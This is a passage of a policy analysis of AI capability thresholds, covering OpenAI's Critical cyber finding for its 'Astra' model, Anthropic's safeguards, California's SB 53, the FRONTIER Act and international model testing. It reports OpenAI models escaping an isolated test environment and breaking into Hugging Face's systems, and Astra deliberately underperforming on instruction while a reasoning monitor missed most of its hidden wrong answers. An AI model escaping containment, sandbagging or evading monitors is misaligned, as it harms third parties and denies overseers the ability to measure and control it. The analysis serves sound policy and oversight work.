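Precautionary safeguards can also become permanent. Anthropic said that it might lift them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but quick tests can no longer show this for a strong model, and slow ones finish after its successor is released. In time, developers will be unable to rule out danger in nearly every leading model, and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. This is tolerable if the only consequence is a filter. If a law delayed releases on the same basis, it would delay almost every frontier model, which a compute threshold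 could do more simply.

A better law would match a developer's duties to the strength of the evidence. It could require filters and strong security whenever the developer can't rule out that its model would seriously help novices, and let a regulator delay a release only when there is positive evidence that it would. Someone other than the developer would have to judge that evidence. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior employee decided whether the company had ruled out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic now says third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and countries should try to agree on standards of evidence.

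## OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cyberattack

Like Anthropic, OpenAI first applied its biological safeguards as a precaution, and it still can't say whether its models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It reached a conclusion about cyberattack in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached its highest threshold for cyberattack, and on 1 September it said that Astra had.

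Both thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy with two capability levels. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI promises safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open a route with no real precedent, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

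### Why the biology baseline stays in 2021

A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

A hypothetical example shows why the baseline year matters. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks with 2021 tools, and a developer must add safeguards once uplift exceeds 5 percentage points. Three models are then released, a year apart.

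| Model | Novices who succeed | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over the previous best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Third | 17% | 12 points | 4 points |

The second model triggers the duty if the baseline is fixed in 2021, but no model triggers it if the baseline moves to include each new model, even though novices' success rate has more than tripled. With a moving baseline, a developer could deliberately avoid the duty by splitting one large improvement into several small releases.

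One reasonable argument for the moving baseline is that if anyone can already download the second model, holding back the third prevents only 4 points of uplift. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles this argument separately. It lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This seems better than moving the baseline, because the company has to make the argument openly.

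But a fixed baseline gets harder to use every year. As with Anthropic's 2023 baseline, testers can't recreate the old internet, and it will soon be hard to find students who learned biology without AI's help. Uplift measured this way also includes improvements that didn't come from the model. Suppose better laboratory kits and instructional videos raise novices' success rate without AI from 5% to 8%, and a new model raises it to 11%. The uplift over 2021 tools is 6 points, enough to trigger the duty, but the model contributed only 3 of them.

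A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing the model with today's tools, excluding advanced AI. Kits and videos could then improve without affecting the result, and AI models could never become part of the baseline. Evaluators would still have to keep AI out of the comparison group's search results.

### How many novices?

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the biology threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. In the first section's invented example, people make 0.02 serious attempts a year. The added risk per year is two in a million if the model enables one attempt in 10,000 to succeed, and one in fifty if it enables all of them. Most regulators would ban a product over the second risk but ignore the first.

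OpenAI relies mainly on proxies, so it has never had to choose. It first rated a model High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
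|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because safety training makes the model decline some questions it could answer. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four tests, though OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated. OpenAI treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and says laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

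The result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still a pass.

None of the scores in the table involves a novice or the tools of 2021, so the fixed baseline has no effect on them. OpenAI also considers earlier laboratory studies and outside testing.

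### Proving that a model can break into hardened systems

A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack in either of two ways. The first is to find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits. Given suitable tools, the model must be able to do this for flaws of any severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

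The threshold gives no number for "many." A regulator could list twenty important systems in advance and set the threshold at success on, say, five. Without a list, the developer or the regulator could cite only the successes or failures that supported its position.

A "hardened" system has extra protections against attack, but the same product can be hardened in one configuration and not in another. For example, the security firm Irregular tested Astra on a browser with its content sandbox, a barrier that confines a program, turned off. In ordinary use the sandbox is on, so Astra's exploit would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser. To settle whether a target is hardened, testers would have to record the exact version and which protections were running.

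A complete attack on an organisation also has to get past its staff. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, which it acknowledges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Success on such a network would be weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended bank.

The evidence that a model worked "without human intervention" would be a complete log of what people told it. In most AI-assisted security research, an expert suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends. Someone who only starts the program and stops it if it becomes dangerous contributes none of that skill, so a rule would have to specify which kinds of messages are allowed.

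### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had recently applied the definition to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, OpenAI found that Sol identified bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself, so the company placed it below Critical.

Astra did much better in tests in early August. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It announced this the next day.

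The *Preparedness Framework* tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new security requirements. It monitored the rest, encrypted and isolated the model more strictly, and planned tests with government agencies and outside organisations. This was defensible, since OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. But it was weaker than the rule in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which treated a model as having crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could rule that out.

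An accident during earlier security tests caused some of the other delays. Different OpenAI models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target the company. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

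On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in and the doubts about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitored Astra whenever it was used with tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. If staff could not show within thirty minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

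OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. The threshold for action had been met, but the company was still working out what to do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and had safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted its most advanced security features to a small group of testers, Axios reported.

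### Did the evidence fit the definition?

By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired an older set of hacking exercises as saturated. GPT-5 had scored 27% on them in August 2025, and another model reached 76% three months later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it recalled from 2024.

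The company then tested Astra on flaws that had become public only after its training data ended. Astra did far better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working on parts of the problem. It broke out of a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version tested lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

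The second browser attack is good evidence for the "hardened" criterion, because it worked against the official release. The trials also come close to meeting the "without human intervention" criterion. People noticed the problem with the first browser and set a new goal, but didn't tell Astra how to reach it.

The finding is weakest on the word "many". The system card describes success on two targets in these trials and doesn't say how many the experts tried. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the finding is also looser than the definition. It refers to "well-protected systems" and to no person "guiding each step", but omits the requirements that the systems be critical and the exploits cover all severity levels. Nobody contested the label because OpenAI was applying it to its own model, but a developer fighting the same finding by a regulator would challenge "many" first.

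Irregular agreed that Astra was a big advance but did not confirm that it could beat the hardest targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34. It found zero-days in a widely used database system and a mobile device, and Irregular concluded that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Its earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, had described "clear limitations against hardened targets", so Irregular found similar limits in two models that OpenAI put on opposite sides of the threshold.

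These findings can both be right. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, which OpenAI had allowed in its own tests, and Irregular's "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than the framework's "hardened". Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular did not say whether Astra met the Critical threshold. The two companies could settle much of the difference by running OpenAI's browser attack on a configuration that Irregular accepts as fully hardened.

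### Why biology is harder to demonstrate

Biology has no equivalent test. A security tester can run an exploit on an isolated copy of the real target and see whether it takes control of the machine. Another laboratory can repeat the attack on the same version of the software. Biologists have to substitute harmless organisms for dangerous ones and then argue about how well the results apply to the dangerous ones. Astra's trials took 12 to 41 hours, while Active Site's took eight weeks and left the size of the uplift uncertain.

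Some of this advantage comes from how OpenAI wrote the thresholds. The Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do by itself, so testing it requires no volunteers, baseline or large sample. A threshold for how much a model helps amateur hackers would require all three. One part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology also concerns what a model can do without human intervention, in this case producing a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment. Testing that would require no novices, but nobody could safely demonstrate it in full.

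Cyber evidence, however, has to stay secret at first. OpenAI withheld product names and attack details because some systems might still be vulnerable. The software's maintainers could check the reports they received, and a regulator could watch the exploit run, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Once the maintainers fix a flaw, the developer can publish the attack, and anyone with the old version of the software can test it.

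A working exploit proves that the model can attack the target, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. The model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning missed about nine in ten of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this, so failed attacks alone won't be enough to show that a later model is below Critical.

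## Harm figures and computing power in American frontier AI laws

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their thresholds as voluntary promises, but California can now fine them for breaking those promises. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In all three laws, computing power determines which models are covered, and a description of harm tells developers what to look for.

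### California's SB 53, clause by clause

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. Developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

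Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk" for each new frontier model.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Falling share prices don't count as damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

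- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion specify only the size of the harm. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability. A biological attack could easily injure more than 50 people, so in practice it matters more whether a model increases the chance of such an attack by one in a hundred or one in a million. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but halving it probably made no difference to how anyone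 would test a model.

SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The previous section suggested a similar comparison, with today's tools without advanced AI. But the exclusion covers only information, and novices also need help applying what they read. The exclusion will also get harder to use as AI-written text spreads online, because nobody can easily tell whether a foundation model wrote a web page.

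Under the law, each large developer sets its own thresholds for how capable a model must be before the developer has to act. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state chose this approach because AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out to be wrong. The state lets companies choose their practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

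This arrangement gives companies another reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to act on "significant" help than a promise to act at 5 points of uplift. A developer can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was stricter. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An outcome threshold would therefore have determined whether a company could release a model.

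Amendments in March 2026 moved the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. They also replaced a test based on compute spending with the $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

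Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition of a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the bill's main distinguishing feature is its requirement for independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but has little to check if a threshold is vague.

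### Too many models and too few

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The think tank cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would double about every 13 months.

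The crowding may matter less than it seems from those numbers, because Epoch AI counts models, and one company may make many of them. The revenue test also spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, and the short report they must still submit takes little work.

The models that the compute threshold misses are a bigger problem, and they include most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a risk summary for any of those models. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, to get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the amendments removed that clause.

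Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know as early as possible whether they are covered. A compute threshold meets all three aims fairly well. A benchmark threshold meets the third poorly because developers cannot test a model before training it, and an outcome threshold meets all three poorly. The reviews therefore seem more likely to produce a new compute figure than a capability test, though the legislature would have to adopt any change.

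### Four proposals to act on capability or danger

Four proposals from the second half of 2026 would rely more on what a model can do. In July, members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In August, the Center for Data Innovation asked Congress to replace the threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended giving California the power to shut models down in an emergency.

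| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How a company could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding, with a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for one | A hearing at the department, then a federal court in Washington |
| Center for Data Innovation | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body | Capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk; CAISI would choose the tests | Left open, but presumably by suing over the definition |
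| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, when the Commerce Department asks | The department's case, which could draw on outside evaluators' reports | By opposing the request in court before any order |
| California's recommendations | The state | Left open in the governor's summary | Left open in the governor's summary |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary review of the evidence. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger were too imminent to wait. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

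Courts could review only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, so a company might wait more than six weeks before anyone outside the department that suspended its model looked at the evidence. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, so a company could lose much of its lead during a suspension that long.

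The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to be near, but the disaster can be years away. A model that already gives novices serious help would qualify even if nobody was planning an attack. Anthropic's draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the same scale as in SB 53, and a judge could read that as requiring signs of an actual attack.

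The bill's process for updating the compute line is also flawed. It requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set the line where it best captures dangerous models, taking better algorithms into account, but allows only increases. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations can match one that needed 10²⁶ two years earlier, and the Under Secretary could not lower the line to cover it.

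The proposed FRONTIER Act deals better with outdated tests. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safeguards. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and a plan for keeping them current, and could lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. King praises the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* for keeping technical standards out of the statute. However, two licensed organisations could reach different conclusions about the same model. They would also apply a loose standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

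Anthropic's draft would make a model harder to stop, as its critics complained. In June the company had asked for government power to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, but the October draft requires the risk to be imminent. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, but named only the wording on overriding state laws.

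The difference between the two bills could matter in a case like Astra. OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capability to finding that it did. The FRONTIER Act would have allowed the Secretary to suspend Astra throughout that period on a preliminary determination. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent while OpenAI itself was still unsure of the model's capability.

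Requiring a judge does protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic recently received. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department relied on export control law, which it had never before used in this way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the department's letter "standardless". The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent a repeat by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid that procedure by giving a different reason.

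California's recommendations leave the most undecided. They would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, and be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is the obvious starting point for defining an emergency, but SB 53 uses it to determine what companies must assess and report. A state that wanted to shut down a product would also have to specify how likely the harm must be.

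Even the existing state laws may not last. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act could override all three. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. It doesn't mention shutdown orders among these duties, so California's proposed emergency power might survive even if SB 53 did not.

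### Do companies get fair notice?

Lawyers commonly object that outcome thresholds are too vague. A developer can count operations, but it can't know in advance whether an official will consider a risk "material" or "imminent", and American courts can strike down a law that leaves people guessing what it forbids. Definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

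The usual reply is that other safety laws use the same kind of wording. American mine inspectors can order people out of a mine as soon as they find an "imminent danger", and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, the Labor Department must ask a federal judge to act. The FRONTIER Act resembles the rule for mines, and Anthropic's draft resembles the rule for other workplaces. Under a chemical plant security law reproduced by CustomsMobile, an emergency order ended automatically if the government hadn't finished reviewing a company's challenge within 30 days, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security stated in writing that the "imminent threat" continued.

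These precedents show that such wording is lawful, but they don't clarify what it means. A mine inspector can measure the gas in a tunnel and knows from a long record of accidents which readings are dangerous. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes.

It is better to punish companies only for disobeying an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would pay up to $10 million a day for ignoring an order, which would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and any available fix. It wouldn't pay a penalty merely because its model posed an imminent risk. New York's original ban would have been much less fair, because a company would have had to guess whether a court would later find its model's risk unreasonable, and could have paid $10 million for guessing wrong.

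An appeal against a final order under the FRONTIER Act could still be weak protection. A court could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, so it would mostly check whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) finds little case law on how this standard works when the government cites national security, although courts have been reaffirming that they can question officials' reasons.

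Published test methods would give a company something more concrete to dispute, but nothing in the bill's emergency procedure requires the Secretary to publish any. The Secretary must include a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods". Congress could make publication compulsory. The department would then have to say in advance how it measures the danger described in the statute, and a company could rerun the tests.

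A company could also challenge the department's definitions. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an energy-efficiency law that covered "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court sided with the department because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference to agencies in 2024, so a court would now choose the better reading itself, unless Congress had given the department the power to define the term. If Congress wants CAISI's definition of a frontier model to survive a similar lawsuit, it will have to grant that power explicitly.

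## Testing the same model in different countries

A company can sue the US Commerce Department over its model, but a government that disagrees with another government about a model has to persuade it with test results. So far, testers in different countries have reproduced one another's scores fairly well when they share their settings, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on which tests matter.

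### Nine participants and four unnamed models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that test AI. Its members include the United States but not China. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an early exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025.

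*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the third exercise. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank them, so they left the models unnamed.

Singapore led the half of the testing that covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The larger model behaved safely on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14% to 35%.

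Those figures come from human graders. Two other AI models also graded the work. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin. If humans passed a model on 46% of tasks, and an AI grader disagreed on 20% of all tasks, always because it was more lenient, the model's score would rise to 66%.

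Humans also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably give different answers. Translation caused more mundane problems, such as when someone translated a name in a task but not in the software tool the task relied on.

The UK led the other half of the testing, which covered hacking. British, European and Australian testers ran two models on two sets of exercises, Intercode and Cybench, changing one setting at a time.

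| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The better model solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench |
| The randomness of the model's answers | One model's Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; the other's barely moved |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | Intercode scores fell by 1 to 6 points |
| Removing one of the main tools | Scores fell slightly, but the models used far more text |
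| Doubling the limit on text | Almost nothing |

The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any other factor, so a treaty that referred to "a recognised hacking test" would leave a model's score largely undetermined. Changing the instructions had no statistically significant effect. But a six-point difference is enough to move a model across a threshold, as Mistral's near miss under the EU formula showed.

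An agreement would also have to define what counts as solving a task. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the two models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A government worried about attackers, who can keep trying, would count a single success as solving the task, while a developer would prefer to use the average success rate.

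Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One task told the models to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. Such faults lower scores and make a model look less capable, so a government that hoped to clear its own country's model would have little reason to look for them.

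### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

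The announcement also reported how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. A tester with a political motive can still report accurate scores, but the motive is a bigger concern when the tester also chooses the tests.

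That choice explains most of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
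| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

CAISI combined its test results on a common scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, and gave the five subject areas equal weight. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of 200 points means three times the odds of solving a task, so DeepSeek V4 should solve about a third of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has a 60% chance of solving.

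DeepSeek V4's weak results on the private tests could mean either that it had trained on the public ones or that it is worse at those skills. It also did badly on the public hacking test, which fits the second explanation. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so the two sides disagreed only about what else should count.

Independent measurements show different trends. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap between the two countries is widening on CAISI's chart but roughly constant on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. All three could be right, because they cover different skills and groups of models. But a rule like the EU's, which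 covers only the most advanced models, might include DeepSeek V4 under one index and exclude it under another.

Small differences in procedure also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the model. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. The same report, dated 8 July, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. A joint British and American report dated 23 July gives it 24% and does not explain the difference. The model would have crossed a threshold of 23% only in the second report.

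The language used in a test can also change the result. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot released its next big model, Kimi K3. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best models managed on about half of the tasks. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

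The model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody gives it a way in. This finding concerns outcomes, but it rests on a single success against a network with no defenders.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that joint assessments by allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as protectionism. Joint assessments would probably persuade other allies, but they are less likely to persuade Beijing, because the second tester would be an American ally. The article also proposes using the results to justify restrictions on Chinese developers, and developers who expect this have good reason not to help the testers.

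China does not appear to have officially rebutted the scores. Its ministries have instead responded to American accusations that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models. The commerce ministry accused Washington of politicising technology and inventing grounds for sanctions. The foreign ministry called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations and smears", according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

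### Red lines and yellow lines

China has its own outcome thresholds. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets a red line for intolerable risk and a yellow line as an early warning. Developers can routinely deploy a model below the yellow line. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, developers should suspend its development or deployment.

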